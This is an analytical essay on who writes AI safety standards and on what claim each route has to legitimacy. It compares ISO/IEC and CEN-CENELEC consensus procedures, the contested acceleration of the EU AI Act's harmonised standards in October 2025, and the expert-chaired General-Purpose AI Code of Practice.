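# Alternatives to Consensus-Based Standards Bodies for AI Safety, and Their Legitimacy

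## How consensus standards are made, and what legitimacy means

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods for a product or process, such as the thread of a screw or the crash test for a child's car seat. Most standards are voluntary. Committees of specialists usually write them under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or, in Europe, under bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. These organisations work by consensus. A committee redrafts a standard until no important interest group, or almost none, still objects on a point of substance, and then the national members vote.

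Standards committees now compete with other bodies on AI safety, especially for the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts have chaired the drafting of a European code of practice, and the European Commission has the power to write specifications itself. Government AI institutes publish testing methods, and AI developers write their own documents, alone or through industry groups. Each of these routes leaves out some part of the consensus procedure. Critics ask what right these bodies have to set rules for everyone else, and defenders reply that the committees' own claim to that right is weaker than it looks. Judging between them requires a fairly exact understanding of what the committees do.

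### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The official definitions of a standard are narrower than the everyday one. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU law on standard-setting, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification for repeated or continuous use, adopted by a recognised standardisation body. ISO's definition, as reproduced by the health-data standards group HL7 UK, also requires agreement, describing a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body". Under either definition, a safety code written by a panel of professors is not a standard, even if every company in the market follows it. This is mostly a matter of labels, and comparing the routes requires the wider, everyday sense.

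If a standard is "voluntary", no authority punishes a company merely for departing from it, but buyers and courts can still give companies reasons to follow it. A hospital that buys scanners can write a safety standard into the contract, and a supplier that departs from it is then in breach. Public buyers do the same in their tenders, and a supplier may find it cheaper to build everything to the tender's standard than to run two product lines. A judge deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care may find that the published standard is the closest available benchmark. The EU's Court of Justice has called harmonised standards part of Union law, though *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads that ruling narrowly.

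Trade law also puts pressure on governments to follow international standards, so standards that are voluntary for companies can shape the law of many countries. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must use international standards as a basis for their own regulations, although *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that the treaty leaves them some freedom over which standard to choose and how to use it. A country that follows an international standard also gains a rebuttable presumption that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

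The strongest link between a standard and the law is a statute that attaches a legal benefit to following the standard. Much of EU product law uses this approach.

### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

Under the EU's method, which goes back to the 1980s, legislators state the result that a product must achieve, and a standard describes a technical way to achieve it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses this method for "high-risk" systems, such as software in medical devices or education. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, show how much the legislators left open. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" and that data have "appropriate statistical properties". An engineer cannot test whether data meets that requirement until somebody decides which properties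 to measure and in which settings.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) divide the procedure for making one into six steps, and the AI Act's standards are a convenient example.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request that sets the content and a deadline. Before issuing the request, it consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded groups that speak for consumers, small firms, workers and the environment, and representatives of the member states must approve the text. The standards organisation then has a month to accept or refuse. It rarely refuses, even when it doubts that it can meet the deadline. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

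The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies. Each runs a committee at home that companies, public agencies and civil-society groups can join, typically for a fee. The committee decides the country's comments and votes, and nominates experts to do the drafting. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national bodies may take the main decisions on a Commission request: whether to accept it, which new work items to open, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. A multinational company can pay for an expert's time in the drafting group, but to influence the final vote it has to persuade national delegations.

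Working groups draft the standards. Those for the AI Act belong to a joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, its chair, Hallensleben (2025), counted more than 140 experts in five working groups with over 40 work items as of late 2024, and estimated that another 1,000 to 2,000 people were contributing through about 24 national committees. CEN and CENELEC pay none of the experts. A code of conduct obliges them to work for the net benefit of the European community, even against the wishes of whoever pays their salary and travel, which is hard for an employee to do. Confidentiality rules forbid them to reveal working drafts. The experts borrow from ISO and IEC documents where they can, partly to save time and partly to keep European rules close to international ones. A draft moves on when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach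 consensus.

The public enquiry comes next. The national bodies share the complete draft with their stakeholders, collect comments and cast a first vote. The comments often conflict, with one country asking for a stricter clause and another for a looser one. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk that country voting against the draft in the next round. It can also reach agreement by deleting the disputed passage, but Pouget and colleagues warn that the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

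The national bodies then vote formally on the draft. If they reject it, it can go back for another round. If they approve it, only small edits are possible before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale.

A published standard brings a special legal benefit only once the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission does so if it finds that the standard satisfies the request and matches the law. In some other sectors it hires private consultants to check suitability during drafting, but for the AI Act it does this itself and comments on drafts. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators and courts presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and argue that it complies with the statute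 directly, at its own expense and risk. Hallensleben therefore describes harmonised standards as "effectively a preferred path to compliance".

The procedure may soon change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications from outside bodies. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, an advocacy group for open technology, and named uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind it. The EU's legislature still has to approve the proposal.

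### What counts as consensus

In their committee rules, ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires the committee to have tried to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity.

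ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto", although many descriptions of consensus standards come close to giving every major interest one. An objection is "sustained" only if the objectors state it at a minuted meeting, an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether the objectors amount to an important part of one. If so, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the dispute but need not succeed, and the losing side can appeal. The chair of a consensus committee therefore exercises much of the personal judgment that critics object to in the chair of an expert-written code, although the committee chair's draft must then pass a ballot.

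At ISO and IEC, a draft must pass two tests in that ballot. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have signed up to work on the committee) must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. If 24 participating members vote, 17 for and 7 against, the draft passes the first test with 71 per cent in favour but fails the second with 29 per cent against. Countries that do not participate in the committee may also vote. If eight of them vote "yes", the negative share drops to 7 out of 32, or 22 per cent, and the draft passes despite the objections of seven participating members. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count.

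CEN and CENELEC have their own voting rules, so these thresholds do not carry over to the AI Act's standards. Hallensleben says consensus in drafting has no exact threshold, though people generally take it to mean close to unanimity. This is compatible with the ISO/IEC rules, which tolerate a fair amount of dissent. A chair still has good reason to aim for near-unanimity in committee, because each unhappy delegation might later vote "no".

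The consensus process takes time even when nobody disagrees. At ISO and IEC, the default periods are 12 weeks for the ballot on a new project, 8 for comments on a committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and 6 for the final vote. These add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting, although committees can sometimes skip a stage. Projects that have not reached the final ballot after 36 months lapse automatically, though they can get one extension of up to a year.

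### The World Trade Organization's six principles

Trade law gives weight to "international standards", which makes it important to know whose documents deserve the name. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for writing them. In the text that appears in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017), they are:

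- Transparency: early notice of new work, drafts for members on request, and enough time for written comments that the authors then take into account.
- Openness: membership without discrimination for the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage from the first proposal to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: no privilege for a particular supplier, country or region, and procedures that try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
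- Effectiveness and relevance: standards that answer regulatory and market needs, keep up with science and do not distort competition. Where possible they should specify performance and leave the design free.
- Coherence: no duplication of, or conflict with, the work of other international bodies.
- Development dimension: practical help for developing countries, so that lack of money or staff does not shut them out.

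Nothing in the list limits international standard-setting to ISO or IEC. Weiss (2016) concludes that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, not the name of the body. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards organisation that stands to gain from this reading, but the text supports him. It follows that a body qualifies by its procedures rather than its age, so a newer group could in principle qualify by adopting the right ones.

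European AI standards show how hard the first principle can be to satisfy in spirit. National stakeholders see a complete draft at the enquiry stage, but the arguments that shaped it stay confidential. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, took up the matter on 27 November 2026, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

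### Input, process and output

In these disputes, a rule is legitimate when the people who must live with it have good reason to accept it, including those who wanted a different rule. Standards bodies cannot justify their rules by elections, as parliaments can. Hallensleben says standardisation "is not democratic", even though members of standards bodies vote. He bases its legitimacy on consensus and on the committees' duty to include everyone a standard affects. He concedes that committees fall short of this in practice, since large companies employ full-time standards experts while academics and civil-society groups fit the work around other jobs.

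Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes two grounds for accepting a decision as legitimate. A rule has input legitimacy when it reflects the wishes of those it governs, or of people who can speak for them. It has output legitimacy when it solves the problem and serves those affected. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, or process legitimacy, which depends on how openly, fairly and competently rule-makers do their work. Schmidt thought that input and output legitimacy can partly make up for each other. In her view, a good process cannot make up for the lack of both, but a secretive or corrupt one can discredit a rule that people would otherwise accept.

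An independent central bank is the standard example. Voters do not choose the people who set interest rates, and legislators have deliberately shielded them from political control, so the bank has little input legitimacy. If inflation stays low, it has high output legitimacy, and most people leave it alone. After a few years of high inflation, people again ask who elected these officials, and the bank cannot defend its authority by pointing to an election.

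Technical standards have traditionally drawn their legitimacy from their results. Food scientists can say how much lead is tolerable, a laboratory can measure it, and few people want a vote on the limit. Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts can produce comparable figures for high-risk AI, because the field is too varied and has no long record of similar products. Some of the questions are also not technical. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed and wanted such decisions kept within the democratic process. The less a rule can be based on measurement, the more its acceptance depends on who wrote it and how. Measurements for much of AI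 safety are still immature, which is why arguments about who should write the standards are so heated.

Accountability is a related idea with a stricter test. Mark Bovens defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these is weaker than accountability. Drafters who answer every public comment, but whom nobody can overrule, are transparent but not accountable in Bovens's sense. A committee that writes a harmonised standard does face such forums, because national bodies can vote the draft down and the Commission can refuse to cite it, but a person harmed by a badly written standard has no obvious forum to turn to.

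These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any safety rule, whoever wrote it. Which law or elected body authorised its authors to write it? Who can review it, and can they change it or strike it down? Who took part, and did their participation make a difference? Do developers follow the rule, and are their systems safer as a result? A route can do well on one question and fail another. The central bank would pass on results but struggle on participation. A committee that included everyone would still struggle on results if it published nothing useful.

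The alternatives to the consensus committee start from quite different positions on these questions, as the formal arrangements for each of them show.

| Route | Who holds the pen | Who must agree | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-chaired code of practice under the AI Act | Appointed independent experts | Participants comment but need not agree; EU authorities assess whether the code is adequate | Providers of general-purpose models can use it to show compliance; no presumption of conformity |
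| Common specifications | The European Commission | A committee of member-state representatives | Presumption of conformity for the requirements they cover |
| Guidance from national governments and AI institutes | Government staff, often after outside comment | The government body that issues it | None by itself; a law, regulator or contract can give it force |
| Developer and consortium specifications | Staff of the companies involved | The developer, or the group's members under its own rules | None by itself; a contract, a tender or a later law can give it force |

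## The case for consensus, and Europe's departure from it in 2025

People who defend consensus standards admit that the committees are slow, but argue that the time is needed to produce a document that companies, regulators and foreign governments are willing to rely on. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to depart from their usual procedure because they were late with the standards for the AI Act.

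### What the time buys

In an essay for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Peter Brown, who works on standards at the law firm Venable, argues that people trust standards in contracts, public tenders and trade negotiations because open, consensus-driven procedures produced them. A supplier in Japan and a hospital in Spain can more readily accept a safety standard if neither the other side nor its government wrote it alone.

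Consensus also forces drafters to deal with informed objections. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, seemed to meet the AI Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that members of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, found that the standard deals with operational risk to an organisation, while the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could have followed the standard faithfully and still managed the wrong risks. The Commission's officials came to the same conclusion, so people outside a committee can catch such mistakes too. An open consultation can also turn up errors, but the drafters are free to leave them uncorrected, whereas a consensus committee has to try to resolve a serious objection before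 it goes on.

Companies that must apply a standard have more reason to accept it if their engineers helped to write it, and those engineers often know what a test costs and whether it works. The European Commission made a version of this argument to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, writing that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards and that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes their expertise. National bodies that vote on a European standard also take on a duty to implement it at home. Brown points out that this still applies to the United Kingdom, which stayed in the European standards system after leaving the EU.

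Defenders also claim that consensus keeps any one firm or government from dictating the result. This holds only if votes are spread widely. Hennessy and Mügge recount that in 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, than the bodies that represent the whole community of stakeholders. The EU responded with the amendment that reserves the main decisions on Commission requests for national bodies. Governments should also keep their distance. Brown writes that nobody designed standards procedures to be "at the beck and call of regulators".

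Defenders of consensus worry most about losing recognition across borders. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can develop a standard in parallel with ISO and IEC and approve it at the same time, so a manufacturer can build to one text for several markets. Brown would like Europe to adopt existing global standards where they fit, and fears that standards written only to implement one jurisdiction's law will isolate its market. He is right about that danger, but the trouble with ISO/IEC 42001 shows why the EU could not simply adopt an existing standard. Experts from countries without an AI Act had no particular reason to write the Act's idea of risk into their text.

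### Why the AI Act's standards were late

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, the same year the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, fourteen months before the final Act appeared in the *Official Journal*. The committee therefore spent the first part of its allotted time working on standards for a law whose wording could still change.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The April deadline passed, and in June the Commission issued a new request that matched the final Act.

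Sources give different dates for the new deadline. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the deadline was August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed it. The committee's secretariat gave the date as August 2026 in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The later date fits the procedure better, since two months would hardly be enough for a public enquiry. Most of the requested standards were unfinished on both dates.

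In the same presentation, the secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. When the committee met in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, contains evidence for both views. The group writing the risk-management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text, a result of letting everybody object. The group writing the standard on datasets was appealing for more contributions, which suggests that too few people knew what to write. Fewer rounds of agreement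 would help the first group, but would not bring the second anybody who knows how to measure whether a dataset is representative.

### The October measures and the protest

CEN and CENELEC began with milder remedies, shortening administrative steps and putting more resources into the work. On 30 September 2025 their Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, stopped registering new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. The freeze was to last until the requested standards had gone through public enquiry.

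At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards of the two organisations took further steps to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. ETUC reported that they also allowed publication without a Formal Vote, the national bodies' last ballot, if the vote at the public enquiry was positive.

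| Stage | Ordinary procedure | October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the draft | A working group redrafts until its experts reach consensus | For six drafts, a small group finishes the text and sends it to the working group for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment through a national body; national bodies cast a first vote | No change |
| Comments from the enquiry | The working group deals with them before the final text | If there is no Formal Vote, the committee deals with them in the next version |
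| Formal Vote | National bodies vote on the final text | No vote if the enquiry result is positive |

The new treatment of comments is more troubling than the loss of the Formal Vote, because national bodies still vote at the enquiry and can stop a bad draft there. In the ordinary procedure, an engineer who finds an error during the enquiry can get it corrected before publication. Under the arrangement described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee would instead take up the comment in the standard's next version, which it would start preparing as soon as it had published the first. Companies would meanwhile follow the uncorrected text, and if the Commission cited it, they would gain a presumption of conformity by doing so.

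The boards relaxed the duty to agree for six important drafts. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a client briefing by the law firm CMS, the drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where consensus was proving particularly hard to reach.

On 23 October the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus procedure. They argued that handing the drafts to handpicked experts went against the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, as reported in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), by the regulatory news service MLex. Project leaders have an interest in keeping control, but they also know the drafts and the arguments behind them better than almost anyone. According to CMS, drafters warned that the quicker process would probably do serious harm to standardisation.

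CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said that they had consulted their institutional partners and the EU-funded stakeholder groups, that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan with the leaders of the working groups and projects. According to ETUC, the plan took the experts' concerns into account.

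It is hard to tell whether the boards broke their rules. CMS says they relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure. But when CEN and CENELEC explained their procedures for the Ombudsman's inquiry, they cited an internal regulation under which a public enquiry is "followed by a Formal Vote". Both accounts could be accurate, since a rulebook can set a normal procedure and also allow departures from it. The objection about core principles does not depend on the answer, because a departure that the rules allow can still remove what people valued in the procedure.

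The dispute soon spread beyond Europe. Brown reports that the global AI standards committee run by ISO and IEC paused parallel development with its European counterpart. He writes that American participants supported the pause and took the October decision as a sign that the EU was putting its own regulatory control ahead of common standards. Some joint work continued. In December, ETUC still listed international drafts on logging AI systems and classifying AI methods among the two committees' shared projects.

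### How far the Commission steered the committee

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the EU keeps control of rules it has delegated to private bodies. They compared CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO/IEC, read more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people. The interviews were off the record, so other researchers cannot check what the interviewees said. The last interview took place in March 2025, seven months before the October measures.

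Formally, the Commission influences standards by requesting them at the start and citing them at the end. In between, it may not interfere in the standards organisations' decisions or the technical content. With the AI Act, it has come much closer to the drafting. Its digital department told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it was involved "much more than usual". By February 2026, seven Commission officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. The Commission told the Ombudsman that these officials help the experts understand the law and take no part in drafting.

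Commission officials observe the meetings without a vote, but they are hard to ignore because the Commission will later decide whether the standard has any legal effect. At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission announced that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. After officials reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed to qualify as a harmonised standard, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also intervened when working-group texts departed from the Act, though the researchers treat this with caution because so few people could confirm it. A Commission policymaker told the researchers that knowledge and good arguments, rather than political pressure, succeed in these meetings. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials could be persuading people on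 the merits while everyone in the room remembers that the Commission makes the final decision.

It is less clear that the Commission brought about the October measures. Hennessy and Mügge argue that if its pressure caused them, they amount to exceptional interference, well beyond the Commission's remit, but they leave open whether it did. The Commission has since acknowledged that it "urged" CEN and CENELEC to address the delay, and its officials spoke in favour of the measures in Copenhagen. Its power to write common specifications itself gave the urging some weight, although it said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use that power. This is good evidence that the Commission pressed for speed, but it does not establish that the Commission asked for a small drafting group or a skipped vote.

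### One standard and a postponed law

A year after the October measures, CEN and CENELEC had produced one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the *Official Journal*. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the Act's requirements on quality management. There is no such presumption yet for data bias, accuracy or human oversight, because all the other requested standards were still in development, European Parliament Research found. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, which are at the centre of most arguments about frontier safety.

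The history of EN 18286 gives little support to the argument for moving faster. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, so a small drafting group played no part in the text that went to enquiry. The comparison is a little unfair, since it is easier to agree on how a company should organise its procedures than on how much bias is acceptable. Still, ten weeks before the end-of-2026 target, none of the six drafts that the boards had singled out had become a harmonised standard.

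By then legislators had postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed to tie the start of those duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets later dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June. Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as those in education and employment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment gives the late standards as one reason for the delay.

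This makes the October decision look worse than it did at the time. The boards could not have counted on a postponement, and as late as 13 November CMS saw no firm sign of a broad delay. But once the deadline for the listed high-risk uses was postponed by sixteen months, the boards had much less reason to publish a standard before answering its critics.

The postponement also shows how much power the committee had, because legislators changed the law's timetable to fit voluntary standards. A job applicant whom the Act should protect from a biased recruitment system will wait sixteen months longer, partly because two private organisations missed their deadlines. Some of the burden of delay therefore falls on people who have never heard of JTC 21, although defenders of consensus tend to treat it as a burden on industry.

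### Whether the committee keeps its legitimacy

Hallensleben argues that a standards body's legitimacy rests on consensus and inclusion. If so, a body that suspends consensus has little else to support its legitimacy.

Supporters of the October measures can reasonably reply that many institutions have emergency procedures, and that a parliament is still a parliament when it cuts a debate short. CEN and CENELEC announced the measures, limited them to the standards for one law, and left the national bodies with a vote. Even a flawless standard would have failed the companies waiting for it if it had arrived long after the law took effect.

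I would say the reply succeeds for the vote and fails for the comments.

 

ISO and IEC define consensus as including an attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments. A positive enquiry vote shows that enough national bodies were willing to accept a draft, but if the committee saves the objections for the next edition, the vote is no evidence that anybody tried to meet them. A standard made this way may be good, and the Commission may be right to cite it, but the committee could not claim consensus in the full sense.

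Brown adds that standards made without an open, consensus-driven process could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines. The legal risk is narrower than this suggests, because the WTO's six principles of 2000 concern international standards, and CEN and CENELEC, as European organisations, could not offer membership to every WTO country. The practical risk is that trading partners stop treating European drafts as a basis for common work, and the pause in parallel development suggests that some did.

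Outside review can replace some of the trust lost when a procedure is weakened. The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, as summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's oversight, so it does not vindicate the October measures, but it does support the idea that a public authority checks the resulting standards.

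The more a standard depends on that check, the more its procedure resembles that of the expert-written codes that defenders of consensus distrust. For the six delayed drafts, a small group of selected experts writes the text, other participants comment without having to agree, and the Commission judges the outcome. An important difference is that the national bodies can still reject the draft when they vote at the enquiry. But anyone who accepts the October measures can no longer argue that a small group should never write a standard, and has to argue instead about who chooses the group and who can overrule it.

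## The case for codes drafted under independent expert chairs

A year before the dispute at CEN and CENELEC, the EU had settled who would choose the drafters of its code for general-purpose AI models and who could overrule them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025. Companies such as OpenAI and Google can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, appointed the experts. The process had more than 1,400 participants, none of whom had a vote on the text.

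### A compromise with a deadline

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT made general-purpose models popular, so negotiators had to decide late in the process what to do about them. Zenner and Kutterer, in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, describe a stand-off. France, Germany and Italy feared that early regulation would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament worried about market concentration and fundamental rights, and wanted a full legal framework. The two sides settled on general duties in the Act, with codes and technical standards to supply the detail. This is an insider's account, since Zenner worked on the negotiations for a member of the Parliament.

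Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, borrowed the idea from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Many auditors thought companies had promised too little in the first version of that code, in 2018. The Commission pushed the companies to do more, brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. According to Zenner and Kutterer, the AI Office used this experience as a blueprint.

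MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints Article 56 of the AI Act as it stood before a 2026 amendment. Under that version, the AI Office had to "encourage and facilitate" codes covering at least the duties of model providers by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, when those duties took effect, the Commission could write common rules itself. Article 56 mentions independent experts only among the groups that "may support the process", and it makes no provision for chairs. Legislators authorised a code without deciding that experts should write it, and the AI Office designed that part of the procedure.

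The code also addressed the lack of harmonised standards for these models. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts called the code a bridge until such standards arrive, but none are on the way, so the code may be needed for a long time.

A company gets less from following the code than from following a harmonised standard. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, although MediaLaws writes that signing the code also brings it. A company can offer its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but the experts warned in their first draft that this evidence is not conclusive. A company may also ignore the code and prove its compliance in another adequate way.

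### From the call to the final text

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024 and gave applicants until 25 August. Academics could join as individuals from anywhere. Companies had to do business in the EU or plan to. Civil-society groups had to have a presence in the EU and show that they represented people the code would affect. A separate consultation, open to everyone, drew more than 430 responses and supplied material for the first draft.

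All the admitted participants together formed the plenary, which met online for the first time on 30 September. It had nearly 1,000 participants at that point, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could join one or more of four working groups:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures against those risks, including cybersecurity;
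- risk management inside the company, including the reporting of serious incidents.

The Act defines systemic risks as dangers that are specific to the most capable models and whose effects can spread widely, for instance to public health or security. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The AI Office picked five chairs and eight vice-chairs from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance. The AI Office selected them all for their expertise, independence and ability to run a large discussion, and also sought a spread of countries and genders.

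The AI Office barred anyone with a financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality from serving as a chair, and it required applicants to declare direct and indirect interests. It paid neither the chairs nor the participants. Experts who draft harmonised standards face no comparable test, and many work for companies that the standard will cover. But the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the chairs' declarations, and its call for applications set no limits on the jobs they could take afterwards. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that, less than a week before the plenary first met, three members of the European Parliament were questioning how the Commission was appointing the chairs.

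The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs received 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants could also attend online meetings, answer polls and type in questions, but each meeting had only ten preselected speakers for a working group of about 300 members, according to MediaLaws. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, each with another round of comments.

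The companies that build the models also met the chairs in separate workshops in each round, because they would have to apply the code. The AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants. MediaLaws complains that civil society and independent experts had no such workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned to hold workshops for civil-society groups and downstream companies, which build products on other firms' models. If those workshops took place as planned, they came only in the last round, when the structure of the code was largely settled.

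The experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late. On 1 August, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission issued an opinion that the code was adequate. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assessed the code itself and agreed.

| Step | Who decided | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to the plenary | The AI Office, using published criteria | Apply |
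| Appointment of chairs and vice-chairs | The AI Office | Volunteer |
| Each draft | The chairs and vice-chairs | Comment in meetings or in writing; providers also met the chairs separately |
| Final text | The chairs and vice-chairs | Providers could state at the closing plenary whether they expected to use it |
| Adequacy | The Commission and the AI Board | No formal role |
| Approval with "general validity" in the EU (optional) | The Commission, with a committee of member-state representatives | No formal role |
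| Signing | Each provider, for itself | No formal role |

### When the chairs could overrule the comments

The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground and called this essential for "reaching consensus", but it didn't define consensus or say what would happen if participants failed to reach it. Its working rule was that the final code should follow what participants had submitted as closely as it could, provided that it still put the Act into practice in a "convincing" way. The chairs had to judge how closely they could follow the comments and what was convincing.

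ISO's voting rules let a large enough minority of countries block a draft. The code's chairs, by contrast, could have kept a measure even if 300 of the 354 written submissions on the first draft had opposed it, on the ground that the Act needed something like it. The call did not require them to explain why.

Counting comments favors organizations with the staff to write them, and a large company can get its trade associations to repeat its point. A chair who judges the arguments instead can give more weight to one engineer who has found a flaw than to fifty letters making the same complaint. But an outsider cannot tell whether the chair set the fifty letters aside because they were weak or because they were unwelcome. In a standards committee, a delegation that gets an unsatisfactory answer can at least vote "no".

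Regulators and AI companies both limited what the chairs could put in the code. The AI Office and the AI Board could find it inadequate if it failed to cover the Act's duties, and providers could refuse to sign if it demanded too much. Two lawyers writing for the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, warned during the drafting that a code without "operational traction" could end up having no practical effect. A large AI company could make the code pointless by refusing to sign, while a consumer group that disliked the text could only object, so even impartial chairs had to consider how the companies would react.

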